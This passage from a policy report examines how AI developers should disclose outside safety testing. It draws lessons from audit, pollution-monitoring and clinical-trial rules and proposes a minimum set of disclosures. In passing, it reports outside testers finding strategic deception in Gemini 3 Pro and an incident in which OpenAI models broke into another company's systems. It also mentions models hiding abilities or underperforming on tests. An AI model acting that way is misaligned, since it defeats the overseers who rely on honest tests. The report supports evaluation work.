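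Trade secrets can justify withholding much more. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms halve the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, so a competitor could gain a lot from learning how a company designs and trains its models. But a competitor would learn almost nothing from reading that a tester had "black-box access for three weeks with the filters off". OpenAI itself recommends that outside evaluators' reports describe the tested model, its safeguards and the computing budget, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns".

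The case for withholding the model version is stronger, because a precise description could reveal how the company built the model. Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary identification number. Readers could then check whether the tested model was the one on sale, without learning anything else about it.

### Individual testers and apparent endorsements

Someone who knows how to make a dangerous virus may not want the public or a hostile government to know that they test AI models. This is a reason to leave out staff names, which the reporting scheme of Staufer and colleagues allows. It rarely justifies leaving out the organisation's name, unless the tester is a lone consultant or a firm so small that its name identifies its staff. In that case, the developer could describe the tester's expertise publicly and give the name to a regulator.

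A tester may also worry that the developer will use its name as a seal of approval. A non-profit that spent four days on hacking tests might not want its name next to the words "safe to release". Stating what the tester did and did not assess addresses this worry better than anonymity does, especially if the tester can approve the wording, as OpenAI's testers could for excerpts in the GPT-5 card. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, published on a Canadian government website, similarly advises evaluators to provide enough information for people to understand, trust and responsibly use their results.

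If the tester still objects, the developer can write that one tester asked to remain anonymous, so that readers at least know whose decision it was.

### Would strict disclosure lead to less testing?

Developers can argue that disclosure rules would make testing slower and rarer. Most testing is voluntary and qualified testers are scarce, so each new duty might discourage companies from commissioning tests or testers from accepting the work. Charnock and colleagues want far more outside scrutiny, but they accept part of this argument. A detailed report takes time to write and to check for sensitive information. A company that invites evaluators in also risks bad publicity and lawsuits.

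The strength of the argument depends on what the developer has to disclose. The developer already knows the tester's name, the dates and the access it gave, so it could publish them in a few lines on launch day. A full account of the methods might take weeks and could follow later, as UK AISI's report on GPT-6.2 Astra did. OpenAI named nine testers of GPT-5 and has kept naming testers since, so a developer can name its testers and still have its models tested extensively. But OpenAI's record can't show how many other organisations would have refused to take part if they were named.

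Disclosure would also put a developer at less of a disadvantage if every large developer had to disclose the same things. Charnock and colleagues suggest saving time with standard contracts and a company employee who coordinates each assessment. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites a March 2024 open letter in which more than 350 researchers and advocates called for a "safe harbor", legal protection for people who test AI models in good faith. With that protection, more outsiders could study models without first negotiating a contract.

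Brundage and colleagues accept that some information is too hazardous to publish, but they argue that this explains far from all of the current gaps. They are making a judgement and have not measured this, but Google's example supports it, because the company was willing to publish its three names outside the safety report.

### Redaction and reports to regulators

Naming the organisation but not its staff solves the problem for most testers. Sensitive findings need a more careful procedure. Charnock and colleagues recommend that the evaluator write a full report and the developer check it for factual errors. The developer could then ask to remove sensitive information, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. The evaluator would keep control of the rest and state whether the cuts affect its conclusions. Brundage and colleagues also propose that auditors who have seen the uncut material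 confirm that the redactions are reasonable.

Actual agreements have been looser. In summer 2026, the non-profits METR and Redwood Research investigated an incident in which OpenAI's models had broken into another company's systems. OpenAI could redact any non-public information except an agreed description of the investigation's scope and terms. METR's report on its exercise with four developers earlier that year omitted some supporting context without marking each omission.

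Charnock and colleagues also describe a weaker arrangement, in which the developer can stop the evaluator from publishing any findings, but the evaluator still announces which company it assessed, why and when. They warn that an announcement without findings could give false reassurance. Readers would still learn more from it about who did the testing and when than they do from xAI's card for Grok 4.20.

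Developers can give a regulator material that is too sensitive to publish, and under the EU's Code of Practice much of this information already goes to the AI Office. The regulator can compare the full report with the published version and question the evaluator about any difference, but the public has to trust the regulator to notice a problem and act on it. Brundage and colleagues recommend giving the full report to the company's board as well.

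### How a double-blind test works

Confidential computing is a technical answer to a narrower problem. An evaluator wants to test a model without showing the developer the questions, and the developer wants to allow the test without handing over the weights. Both can send their material to a secure enclave, a protected area of a computer where the chip encrypts everything in memory so that even the computer's owner can't read it. Trask and colleagues describe the procedure roughly as follows:

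1. One side starts an enclave, usually on rented cloud computers. The chip produces a digital fingerprint of the software inside and signs it with a key derived from secrets that the manufacturer built into the chip.
2. Both sides compare the fingerprint with the software they expect. If it doesn't match, they send nothing.
3. The developer uploads the model and the evaluator uploads the questions, both in encrypted form.
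4. Each side reviews the other's code. Either can hide parts of its own code, as long as the hidden parts use only approved functions that cannot send data out.
5. When both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and sends the results to whichever side they agreed should have them.

### Google's double-blind pilot

Google DeepMind tried this with one of its smaller models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the pilot on 27 August and referred readers to a technical report for the details. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, ran the first test. It used prompts that MLCommons, a developer of AI benchmarks, had never shown to any model, on subjects from weapons to self-harm. The Singapore AI Safety Institute then tested the model with its own prompts about harmful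 content in Singapore. OpenMined, another non-profit, supplied the software that coordinated the exchange, and the tests ran on Google's cloud.

According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the model's responses. In AVERI's test, its staff decrypted and judged the responses. In an earlier trial in 2024, Anthropic and UK AISI used only public material, including GPT-2, an old model that anyone can download.

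Google named every organisation involved, so the pilot is itself an example of keeping a test's contents secret without hiding the tester.

Trask and colleagues disclose gaps in this protection. Google could not readily rebuild its software from open components, so the evaluators could not inspect all of the code, which AVERI knew and accepted. Outsiders also can't reproduce the enclave's operating system to confirm that it matches the published source code, and Google's own services signed and verified the fingerprint. An enclave normally protects users from the cloud provider unless the provider colludes with the chip's manufacturer. In this pilot, Google was both the cloud provider and the developer that the evaluators wanted to keep their prompts from, so they still had to trust it to some extent.

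Larger models will be harder to test this way because the biggest need many chips working together, whereas Flash Lite ran on a single Nvidia chip. Encryption adds less than 5% to the computing work, and Trask and colleagues found that legal agreements and code review were the main bottleneck. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a review of the field, concludes that secure infrastructure can allow deeper scrutiny with limited loss of security, but that practice lags behind what is possible.

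The public can verify much less than the participants can. The technical report contains no scores, so readers don't know how often the model gave harmful answers. They also can't judge how demanding the secret prompts were. The fingerprint identifies the software in the enclave, but doesn't by itself prove that the weights Google loaded were the ones its customers use. Half of the report's 30 authors worked at Google, so it isn't an independent account. But because the evaluators are named, anyone can ask AVERI or the Singapore institute whether the tests took place as described.

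## What happened in other fields when testers had to be named or made independent?

Simply naming testers has had mixed results. In Britain, company audits seemed to improve after the law required the partner in charge to sign the report, but a similar US rule had little measurable effect. The clearest improvement came in Gujarat, India, where researchers changed who chose and paid pollution auditors and had other people recheck the auditors' readings. Far fewer large heart trials reported success after researchers had to register trials, though registration may not be the only reason.

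### What a laboratory has to put in its report

ISO/IEC 17025 is the international standard that accreditation bodies use to decide whether a testing or calibration laboratory is competent. *ISO/IEC 17025 Crosswalk* (2018), from the US standards institute NIST, lists the core contents of a test report, including the laboratory's name and address, the place of testing and the customer. *Common Requirements for Reports (Test, Calibration, or Sampling)*, an unofficial summary, adds the method and a description of the item tested. The report must also identify the person who authorised it.

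| Item in the report | What it lets a reader check |
|---|---|
| Laboratory's name and address | Whether the laboratory did the work and holds accreditation for that kind of test |
| Place of testing | Whether the work happened on the customer's premises |
| Customer | Who commissioned the test |
| Identity and, where necessary, condition of the item | Whether the tested item is the one on sale |
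| Method | How the test worked, and whether another laboratory can repeat it |
| Person who authorised the report | Who answers for the result |

Google's description of a "similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro would fail this standard because it doesn't identify the item tested. The standard also requires a statement that the results relate only to the items tested. European Accreditation's *Question on Reporting* considers a laboratory that left this statement out because it had already given the product's serial number, and concludes that every report needs the statement, even if the customer agrees in writing to drop it.

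The other requirements are less strict. PJLA's *Reporting Results* (2024) reproduces wording that lets a laboratory omit an item if it has "valid reasons". Someone who wrote to European Accreditation about naming test methods asked what those reasons might be.

The standard also covers only the laboratory's report, which goes to the customer. A manufacturer can still advertise a product as "independently tested" and keep the report private, much as an AI developer can summarise a test in a system card without publishing the tester's account.

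### Naming the partner who led an audit

The standard sets out what a full report contains, but it isn't evidence that such rules change behaviour. There is better evidence from accounting. Large companies hire an accounting firm to check their accounts, and the public has long known which firm. New rules also made public the name of the partner who led the work. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Investors Care Who Led the Audit?* (2024) summarises the US debate. Supporters expected partners to feel more accountable and investors to look up the partners' records, while opponents thought that firms' internal controls and outside oversight already kept partners careful.

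British law has required audit partners to sign their reports for financial years ending in April 2009 or later. Carcello and Li (2013), in *Costs and Benefits of Requiring an Engagement Partner Signature*, compared British companies before and after the change, and with similar companies in the US and elsewhere in Europe. Abnormal accruals fell significantly in the first year. These are unusual gaps between reported profit and cash flow, which can be a sign that managers have adjusted the figures. Auditors also issued more reports with reservations and charged more.

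The US rule took effect on 31 January 2017. *Audit partner identification and characteristics* (Burke, Hoitash and Hoitash, 2019) found that audit quality and fees both rose in its first year. *What's in a Name?* (Cunningham, Li and colleagues, 2019) also found some improvement, such as lower abnormal accruals, when simply comparing the same companies a year apart, although auditors seemed more likely to give a wrong opinion on a company's internal controls. Other changes that year could have affected these results.

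To separate the rule's effect from other changes, Cunningham and colleagues added two comparison groups. In the first, companies had already named their audit partner at shareholder meetings and posted the recording or transcript online. In the second, companies' audit reports came out shortly before the rule began. If naming partners improved audits, companies newly subject to the rule should have improved more than either group. Eight of nine measures of audit quality showed no statistically significant difference. The exception was that companies newly subject to the rule became quicker to recognise bad news in their earnings. Fees rose about 4% relative to the first group, but not significantly relative to the second.

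A result like this can mean the study was too small to detect an effect, so Cunningham and colleagues also calculated how large an effect they might have missed. For abnormal accruals, the US data were compatible with anything from a fall of 0.019 to a rise of 0.014. Carcello and Li estimated a fall of 0.041 in Britain, more than twice the largest fall in that range. The US rule may have had some effect, but probably a much smaller one than Carcello and Li found in Britain.

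### Why the British and US results differ

In Britain, the audit partner signs the audit report itself. In the US, the firm files the partner's name on a separate form, up to 35 days after the audit report first appears in a filing with the securities regulator. Some investor groups had wanted a signature because they thought signing would make partners feel more responsible. Accounting firms objected to putting names in the report, partly because it could expose partners to lawsuits. The separate form was a compromise.

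US partners may also have had less room to improve when they were named, because they were already under pressure from private lawsuits and a regulator that could penalise them personally. Britain, by contrast, does not allow class actions, in which many investors sue together.

Cunningham and colleagues could not tell which explanation was right. Evidence from the Netherlands suggests that a signature alone isn't enough. Cunningham and colleagues report that *Audit Quality Effects of an Individual Audit Engagement Partner Signature Mandate* (Blay, Notbohm and colleagues, 2014) studied a signature rule there and found no substantial change in audit quality.

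Naming can also make testers more cautious without making them more accurate. *U.S. Audit partner identification and auditor reporting* (2022) found that auditors issued more warnings that a company might not survive after the US rule, but the rate of false alarms also rose. Cunningham and colleagues left these warnings out of their study because an accounting standard on the same subject changed at about this time.

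A name is more useful when readers can connect it to a record. CPA Practice Advisor describes an experiment in which people chose a company to invest in. The strongest performer shared an audit firm with a company that had accounting problems. About 77% of participants chose the strongest performer when they knew only about the shared firm, but about 63% did when they also knew that the two companies had the same audit partner. Real investors may not look this closely, since early studies found no significant market reaction when firms filed audit partners' names.

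Withholding names can also hurt people who did nothing wrong. Partners at the accounting firm KPMG were involved in misusing confidential information about the regulator's planned inspections. *Is Audit Partner Identification Useful?* (2023) explains that KPMG did not name them, so investors could not tell partners who had lost their jobs over the scandal from those leaving a client through routine rotation.

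Britain later required auditors to say more about the audit, including the main risks they had considered and the size of error they treated as important. *Impact of Auditor Report Changes on Financial Reporting Quality and Audit Costs* (Reid, Carcello and colleagues, 2019) linked this change to better financial reporting. This is some evidence that describing the method, and not only naming the tester, can help, though other things may have changed at the same time.

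### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Pollution auditors in Gujarat were licensed and known to the regulator, but many still filed false reports. Since 1996 the state has required many of its dirtier factories to hire a certified auditor, who visits three times a year to measure pollution. An auditor who files false reports can lose the certificate. But the factory chooses and pays the auditor. Factories reported paying about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile plant would cost roughly 40,000, so many auditors probably weren't taking all the measurements.

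Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator on a two-year experiment at 473 plants. About half, chosen at random, moved to a new system:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund.
- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings.
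- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also rechecked plants under the old system. Auditors had reported about 85% of readings as within the legal limit, but the colleges found only 56% within it. For particles in boiler smoke, auditors reported 7% of plants over the limit, while the colleges found 59% over. Many of the auditors' readings were just below the limit, which made plants look compliant but not suspiciously clean.

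The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. It did so even among audit firms that worked under both systems at once, so the improvement wasn't just the result of better auditors joining. Some false reporting continued under the new system, where 39% of particle readings were still just below the limit, compared with 14% in the rechecks.

Plants under the new system also polluted less, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. The reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which were most at risk from an honest report. The regulator threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, compared with under 10% where readings were less than 1.5 times the limit.

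Duflo and colleagues tested the changes as a package, so they can't say how much each one contributed. Reported pollution jumped when auditors began to be paid for accuracy, which suggests that the pay helped. They also argue that the changes depend on each other. Even with rechecks, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable to auditors if factories still chose them. Without rechecks, auditors could keep the higher fee without reporting more accurately. The experiment lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the people doing the rechecks might eventually collude with the auditors.

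### Registering heart trials

A medical trial can measure many outcomes, and researchers who choose which one to emphasise after seeing the results can make an ineffective treatment look useful. The US registry ClinicalTrials.gov requires them to state their main outcome in advance.

*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with two of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones.

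The later trials also show how registration could have caused the difference. Twelve of the 25 found a significant benefit on a heart-related outcome other than their main one. If the researchers had been free to choose the main outcome after seeing the results, these trials might have looked successful.

Kaplan and Irvin looked for other explanations for the drop. The share of trials that compared a treatment with a placebo barely changed, from 60% to 64%, so tougher comparisons don't explain it. A loss of industry support doesn't explain it either, since 23 of the 25 later trials had some. But ordinary heart care had improved, which makes it harder for a new treatment to show an additional benefit, and the institute had become more involved in running the trials. Because there were few trials and several things changed around 2000, Kaplan and Irvin did not claim that registration caused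 the decline.

Another reason for caution is that 18 of the 25 later trials probably registered partway through, which gives weaker protection than registering before the first patient enrols. Those 18 had received their first funding in the 1990s, but the registry opened to the public in 2000. The 8% may also be unusually low. *Agreement Between Mega-Trials and Smaller Trials* reviewed 120 very large trials and found that 33 (28%) significantly favoured the treatment on the main outcome.

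### Seals of approval that hide a connection

The US Federal Trade Commission treats some vague claims of outside approval as deceptive. Under its guidance on environmental advertising, in eCFR's *Certifications and seals of approval*, a company should not falsely imply that an independent third party certified its product. It should also disclose any "material connection" with the certifier, meaning a link that could affect how much weight people give the endorsement.

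The FTC treats industry control over a certifier as more serious than payment for certification. In one of its examples, a paper company pays a non-profit a reasonable fee for certification and doesn't have to disclose the payment, because customers expect certification to cost money. In another, most of a certifier's board members are outsiders, but industry members can veto changes to its standards. A seal that implies this certifier is independent would be deceptive.

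Sometimes a tester's name is enough to disclose its ties to industry. A seal from "The Forest Products Industry Association", for example, probably doesn't mislead anyone about independence. OpenAI gave readers a similar clue when it named Microsoft, its investor, as a tester of GPT-5.

The FTC also advises companies not to use environmental seals that don't convey what they are based on, because people will assume that the product is good for the environment in general. "Independent experts tested the model" may similarly suggest that they tested everything important. In September 2015 the FTC sent warnings to five certifiers and 32 businesses, according to *"Green" Certifications and Seals Do Not Have FTC Approval* (2015), a law firm's note. The published letters did not name the recipients, so shoppers couldn't tell which seals to doubt.

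This guidance covers environmental claims, so it does not set rules for system cards. But it is based on the federal ban on deceptive advertising, which is much broader, and an AI company that advertised a test as independent while controlling the result could face a similar complaint.

### What carries over to AI testing

In both Britain and the US, investors already knew the accounting firm, and the rules added only an individual's name. Readers of some system cards don't even know the organisation, so the audit studies don't show that naming an AI tester is pointless. If anything, the weak US result suggests that developers can protect individual testers by withholding their names without readers losing much information, as long as the developers name the organisation.

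The laboratory rule on identifying the tested item is easy to copy, since a developer only has to number each version of a model. Identifying the method is harder because AI evaluators have few settled methods, whereas laboratories often use published ones that other laboratories can look up and repeat. A small change in set-up, such as letting the model produce more text, can also alter the result considerably, so the name of an AI test is of limited use without its settings.

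AI testers also have no licence to lose. An accreditation body can withdraw a laboratory's accreditation, and Gujarat's regulator can strike off an auditor. An AI tester that does careless work mainly risks its reputation and future contracts.

Central payment would be the simplest of the Gujarat changes to adopt. Developers could pay into a fund that hires the testers, without anyone having to agree on methods. Random assignment works best when testers are interchangeable. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year, all certified to take the same measurements, but only a few organisations can test whether a model helps with biological weapons. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where they need time to learn about a client. An outside body could also give AI testers longer assignments, choosing from a short list of qualified testers.

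A second evaluator could recheck a result if the developer kept an exact copy of the tested model and provided access to it with the same settings. But in Gujarat, researchers could compare more than a thousand pairs of readings, enough to reveal a bias despite daily changes in pollution. A new AI model may go through only a handful of outside tests, and two competent evaluators can get different results, so one mismatch would not show that either had been dishonest.

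Honest reports also reduced pollution in Gujarat because the regulator could shut down plants. AI developers rarely face a comparable penalty for a bad test result, and the Belfer Center study found no documented response to most of the serious findings it examined. Better testing might therefore give the public more accurate information without making the models safer.

Registration depends least on settled methods or licences. A developer could give an outside body a list of its planned tests and testers, then account for each one when it releases the model. This would expose a company that hired three testers and reported only the most favourable result. It would work less well for open-ended attacks, because skilled testers change their approach as they learn about the model, but the developer could still register who would do the work, on what subject and for how long. The institute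 that funded the heart trials could insist on registration. AI developers commission and often pay for their own outside tests, so regulators or large customers would have to press them to register.

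## Which disclosures would make a claim of outside testing checkable?

Eleven disclosures would make most claims of outside testing checkable, and a developer could fit nearly all of them on one page. The two most useful for the effort they require are the tester's name and a short statement from the tester confirming the developer's account. Existing proposals cover test methods thoroughly, but most omit who did the testing or who paid for it. Even with all eleven disclosures, a reader could not verify that a model is safe.

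### A minimum set

Each disclosure in the table would help someone expose a particular error.

| Disclosure | Error it could expose | Who could expose it |
|---|---|---|
| Organisation that did the testing | The test never took place, or the tester lacked the expertise | The organisation, or anyone who asks it |
| Payment and other ties | The developer presents a dependent tester as independent | Journalists, former staff, other evaluators |
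| What the developer asked it to test | The developer presents a narrow test as a general one | The evaluator |
| Exact model version and active safeguards | The developer applies a result from one model to another | The evaluator, or a later tester who gets different results |
| Access given and access refused | The tester could not have seen the problem | The evaluator |
| Time and effort | The test was a token one | The evaluator, from its logs |
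| Method | The test was too easy or measured the wrong thing | Other specialists |
| Results, including adverse ones | The developer reports only the good news | The evaluator, or anyone who repeats the test |
| Author of the summary | The developer presents its own interpretation as the tester's | The evaluator |
| Tester's right to publish | Readers mistake enforced silence for agreement | The evaluator, or a regulator who reads the contract |
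| Confirmation by the tester | Any mistake in the other ten | The evaluator |

A useful disclosure of payment would state who paid the tester, whether they paid in money or in credits for using the model, and whether the developer provides more than a set share of the tester's income. Brundage and colleagues note that other kinds of auditing often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of an auditing firm's annual fees, though the limit for AI may have to be higher because there are so few leading developers. The disclosure would also cover shareholdings, since many AI experts own shares in companies they might examine.

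*Best Practice*, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed in July 2026, advises evaluators to record the model's provider and settings as well as its version number, because two services can run the same underlying model with materially different abilities. It also advises them to record whether safeguards were on and to justify the choice. Staufer and colleagues would add a statement of what would make the result obsolete, such as substantial further training. If Google had published such a condition for the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro, readers could have judged whether the results still applied to Gemini 3.1 Pro.

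The number of days spent testing is a poor measure of effort, because one tester may make a thousand times as many attempts as another in the same week. In its May 2026 playbook, OpenAI recommends reporting the number of attempts, the amount of text the model could process, the time and the cost. Where possible, evaluators should also give the expected cost of each success. If a model completes an attack in only 2% of attempts, but each attempt costs $5, an attacker would still spend only about $250 per success.

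Specialists can use a published method to find problems that other readers would miss. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model's scores on six chemical and biological tests only with those of other Gemini models. Reed and colleagues added the scores of human experts. The model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Anthropic's report on Claude Opus 4 described a private test of 33 questions about biological weapons but gave no sample question, so readers couldn't tell whether the model had to recall facts or to reason and plan.

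A score also means little without the number of attempts behind it. Advice for evaluators from ISED, a Canadian government department, gives the example of a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly. The 95% confidence interval for that score, which allows for the particular choice of questions, runs from 74% to 89%, so a model that scores 87 may be no better. Similarly, if a model gives no harmful answers in 300 independent attempts, the true rate of harmful answers could still be as high as about 1%, by the usual 95% standard.

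A confirmation by the tester could be as short as this invented one:

> We have read this section. It describes our tests accurately and includes every finding we consider important, except where the developer has marked a redaction.

An evaluator that disagreed with a developer's summary of its testing could refuse to sign a confirmation or could state which part was wrong. OpenAI showed its GPT-5 testers the summaries of their testing before publication, so publishing the testers' replies would have added little work. A confirmation is also useful when details are too dangerous to print. Under STREAM, the reporting checklist that Reed and colleagues applied, a developer can leave out a sensitive detail and still meet the criterion if a third party attests to it.

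### Where the existing proposals differ

The "audit card" of Staufer and colleagues is the most comprehensive existing proposal, and a developer could publish one separately or include it in a system card. The card describes who the auditors were, what they evaluated and how, their access and resources, how the developer chose and paid them, and any independent review. Whoever completes it must also justify the choices made and state the assumptions and limitations.

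STREAM is more detailed but covers only chemical and biological tests. Its checklist includes how long developers had to interpret the results before release and any notable disagreement about what the results meant. But a developer could satisfy the whole checklist without naming an outside tester or stating who paid for the test.

ISED advises evaluators to disclose, at a minimum, the purpose of the test, the method, the model and settings, the limits of the results, and any conflicts of interest. It recommends giving different amounts of detail to the public, to trusted bodies such as governments, and to the developer. The international network's document covers only automated tests. Its guidance on record-keeping is strong, but it doesn't cover payment or naming.

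OpenAI's May proposal lists six details that an outside evaluator's report should include:

- the kind of claim the test supports
- the content of the tasks
- the tested system, including its safeguards
- the budget
- how the testers drew out the model's abilities
- how they checked for distortions, such as a model exploiting flaws in the scoring

| Proposal | Tester's identity | Payment and ties | Version and safeguards | Time and effort |
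|---|---|---|---|---|
| Audit cards (Staufer and colleagues) | Expertise and background, which can be anonymous | How the developer chose and paid the tester | Safeguards, and whether the test covered a model or a wider system | Time, computing power and funding |
| STREAM, as applied by Reed and colleagues | No | No | Both | Number of runs |
| Canadian advice (ISED) | Relationship with the developer | Conflicts of interest | Version and settings | No |
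| International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science | No | No | Both | Number of trials |
| May 2026 playbook (OpenAI) | No | No | Both | Attempts, time, amount of text and cost |

The proposals differ on public naming, mostly because several don't mention it. Audit cards allow anonymous descriptions, which protect individuals, but a description such as "three experienced virologists" doesn't tell readers whom to ask. ISED doesn't explicitly require a name, although an evaluator could hardly disclose its relationship with the developer without identifying itself. A minimum set of disclosures should include the organisation's name but not its staff's names.

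They also differ on whether a developer gets time to fix problems before publication. In September 2026, OpenAI proposed giving developers this time and letting them request redactions, according to *OpenAI names the four things it wants safety assessors to test* (Constantin, 2026). Brundage and colleagues also expect audits to allow repairs before publication. ISED and the international network set no rule on this.

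Delaying publication is reasonable when the finding describes a weakness that attackers could use. But the published report may then describe only the repaired model, leaving readers unaware that there was a problem. The report should include the original finding, the date the developer learned of it and the result of the retest, as SecureBio's did for GPT-6.2 Astra. Publication also needs a deadline, or a slow repair could postpone it indefinitely. The EU's limit of 30 business days for tests after release would be a sensible starting point.

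Constantin reports that OpenAI's September document defines a safety claim as a specific assertion about a model that evidence can test. The claim should state the risks and conditions it covers, its assumptions and its limits. "Independent experts found no serious concerns" is too vague to test and includes none of these details.

### An evaluator that published its own terms

An evaluator can disclose much of this before it starts work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, published on 13 November 2026, sets out the terms of the pilot. Staff from the non-profit laboratory were to spend six weeks inside OpenAI, starting in early December, and review its internal tests for behaviour such as deception and manipulation.

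Transluce is not accepting payment, but OpenAI covers the computing costs and provides devices and workspace. OpenAI also approves individual staff and decides on requests for more access. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions. It also plans to describe its working conditions using AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that, according to Brundage and colleagues, requires evaluators to disclose financial dependence and other conflicts.

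OpenAI can request redactions of non-public information, and the agreement bars Transluce from publishing results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The absence of bad news about those models in the final report is therefore not evidence that they are safe. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

These terms also let readers check a promise by OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. On 12 September, he pledged to give embedded evaluators the same access as employees, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Transluce stated that its access was not comparable to an employee's. Safety researchers thought the programme fell far short of what the company had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded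 assessments* names three other organisations in the programme: Apollo Research, METR and Goodfire. If OpenAI had announced only that "independent experts" would work inside the company, outsiders would have found it much harder to compare the programme with Altman's promise.

### Access levels

A developer could use two scales published in January 2026 to summarise several of these disclosures in a short label. The first, from Charnock and colleagues, grades the access an evaluator had for one test.

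At Access Level 1 (AL1), the evaluator has black-box access, including the model's written reasoning, a helpful-only version and the ability to switch filters off. The evaluator also gets basic information about training, some details of the safeguards and at least 20 business days for testing. A reader can conclude from a clean result at this level that prompting revealed no obvious danger.

AL2 adds grey-box access. Evaluators can train the model further on their own data and see the probability it assigned to each word and how the filters respond. A clean result is stronger evidence because specialists tried to bring out the danger through training and failed.

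At AL3, the evaluator can examine and alter the model's internals, read the developer's full internal test reports, and work for more than 20 business days. A reader could then have some confidence that the model was not hiding an ability or deliberately underperforming. When Charnock and colleagues wrote, no outside evaluator had tried white-box testing on a model whose developer keeps the weights private.

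A developer should publish the details behind the label because a test can meet one part of a level and fail another. SecureBio tested GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards but had only about 15 business days, so the test would not meet AL1's time requirement. Better access of one kind also can't always make up for worse access of another. Charnock and colleagues note that some hidden behaviours are very hard to find with black-box access, even for an evaluator who has seen all the training data.

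### Assurance levels

The second scale, Brundage and colleagues' AI Assurance Levels (AALs), grades how confident an auditor can be. It covers a company's practices as well as its models, and the higher levels allow for the possibility that the company is lying.

| Level | What the auditors do | What a reader could conclude | What could still be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Test one system for a few weeks, relying heavily on the company's statements | Standard tests found no glaring problem in this system | Abilities that need skill to draw out; any deliberate concealment |
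| AAL-2, moderate | Work for months with grey-box access, interview staff and repeat some internal tests | The company ran the sampled tests as described, on the model now in use | Problems outside the sample; secret training runs; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Monitor the company for years, with white-box access and authority to examine anything | Most concealment and corner-cutting would have come to light | Tampering with the monitoring itself; collusion between several parties |
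| AAL-4, very high | Send several independent teams, check the hardware and make unannounced inspections | The conclusion holds even if the company tried hard to cheat | Evasion methods that nobody has yet thought of |

Brundage and colleagues described AAL-1 as the peak of practice in January 2026 and recommended AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They considered AAL-3 very difficult then and AAL-4 infeasible. They roughly estimated that AAL-1 would cost $300,000 to $600,000 per assessment, AAL-2 $1 million or more, and the top two levels several million dollars a year. AAL-1 is expensive for a small developer but minor for a company that spends billions on computing.

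The two scales don't match exactly. An AAL-1 auditor can see the model's scores for each possible next word, which Charnock and colleagues don't include until AL2. A developer that writes "level 1 access" would have to say which scale it means.

### Google's finding on deception, field by field

In its Gemini 3 Pro report, Google wrote that outside testers had found a "substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". The table applies the minimum set to that claim, with safeguards on a separate row. A blank cell means the report does not give the information.

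| Field | What Google disclosed |
|---|---|
| Organisation | |
| Payment and other ties | |
| What Google asked it to test | Misalignment, with methods that the testers defined |
| Model version | A "similar earlier version" |
| Safeguards | |
| Access | |
| Time and effort | |
| Method | Situations where the model could gain an advantage through deception or sabotage |
| Results | A "substantial propensity" in "limited circumstances" |
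| Author of the summary | Google |
| Right to publish | |
| Confirmation by the tester | |

Google later named three organisations that test its models, including Gemini 3, but not which of them ran this test, so the first cell stays blank. Only five of the 12 rows have an entry, and the entries for version, method and results are too vague to check. A checkable version of the claim would look like this:

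> Google [paid / did not pay] [organisation] to test [version number], an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, for misalignment. The testers worked from [date] to [date], with [access] and safeguards [on / off]. They put the model in [number] situations where it could gain an advantage through deception or sabotage. It used strategic deception in [number] of them, when [circumstances]. Google wrote this summary. [Organisation] [has / has not] confirmed it and [may / may not] publish its own report.

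Naming the organisation would help most, because a reader could then ask the testers about most of the other missing details. If Google disclosed the circumstances and the number of situations, another laboratory could run a similar test on the released model and see whether the deception persisted. Google might reasonably describe the circumstances only in general terms, to avoid spoiling the test for later models. Even a general description would help a business judge whether its own use of the model resembled those circumstances.

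### Which disclosures to ask for first

A buyer or regulator that can't get all eleven disclosures could ask for them in this order, which weighs how much checking each one allows against what it costs the developer:

1. **The organisation's name and its confirmation.** The name takes one line and the confirmation a few hours of the tester's time. Together they give the evaluator a chance to correct everything else.
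2. **The model version, safeguards and access.** These cost the developer almost nothing, and readers need them to judge whether the result applies to the product they use.
3. **The scope, dates and effort.** These also take a few lines. They would expose a test that was too narrow or too brief to support the claim.
4. **The summary's author, the right to publish, and payment and ties.** Each is short, but the developer may have to change a confidentiality agreement before it can describe the terms.
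5. **The results, including adverse ones.** They are among the most useful items for readers, but the developer may need time for repairs and a security review.
6. **The full method.** It takes the longest to write and redact, and mainly specialists can use it.

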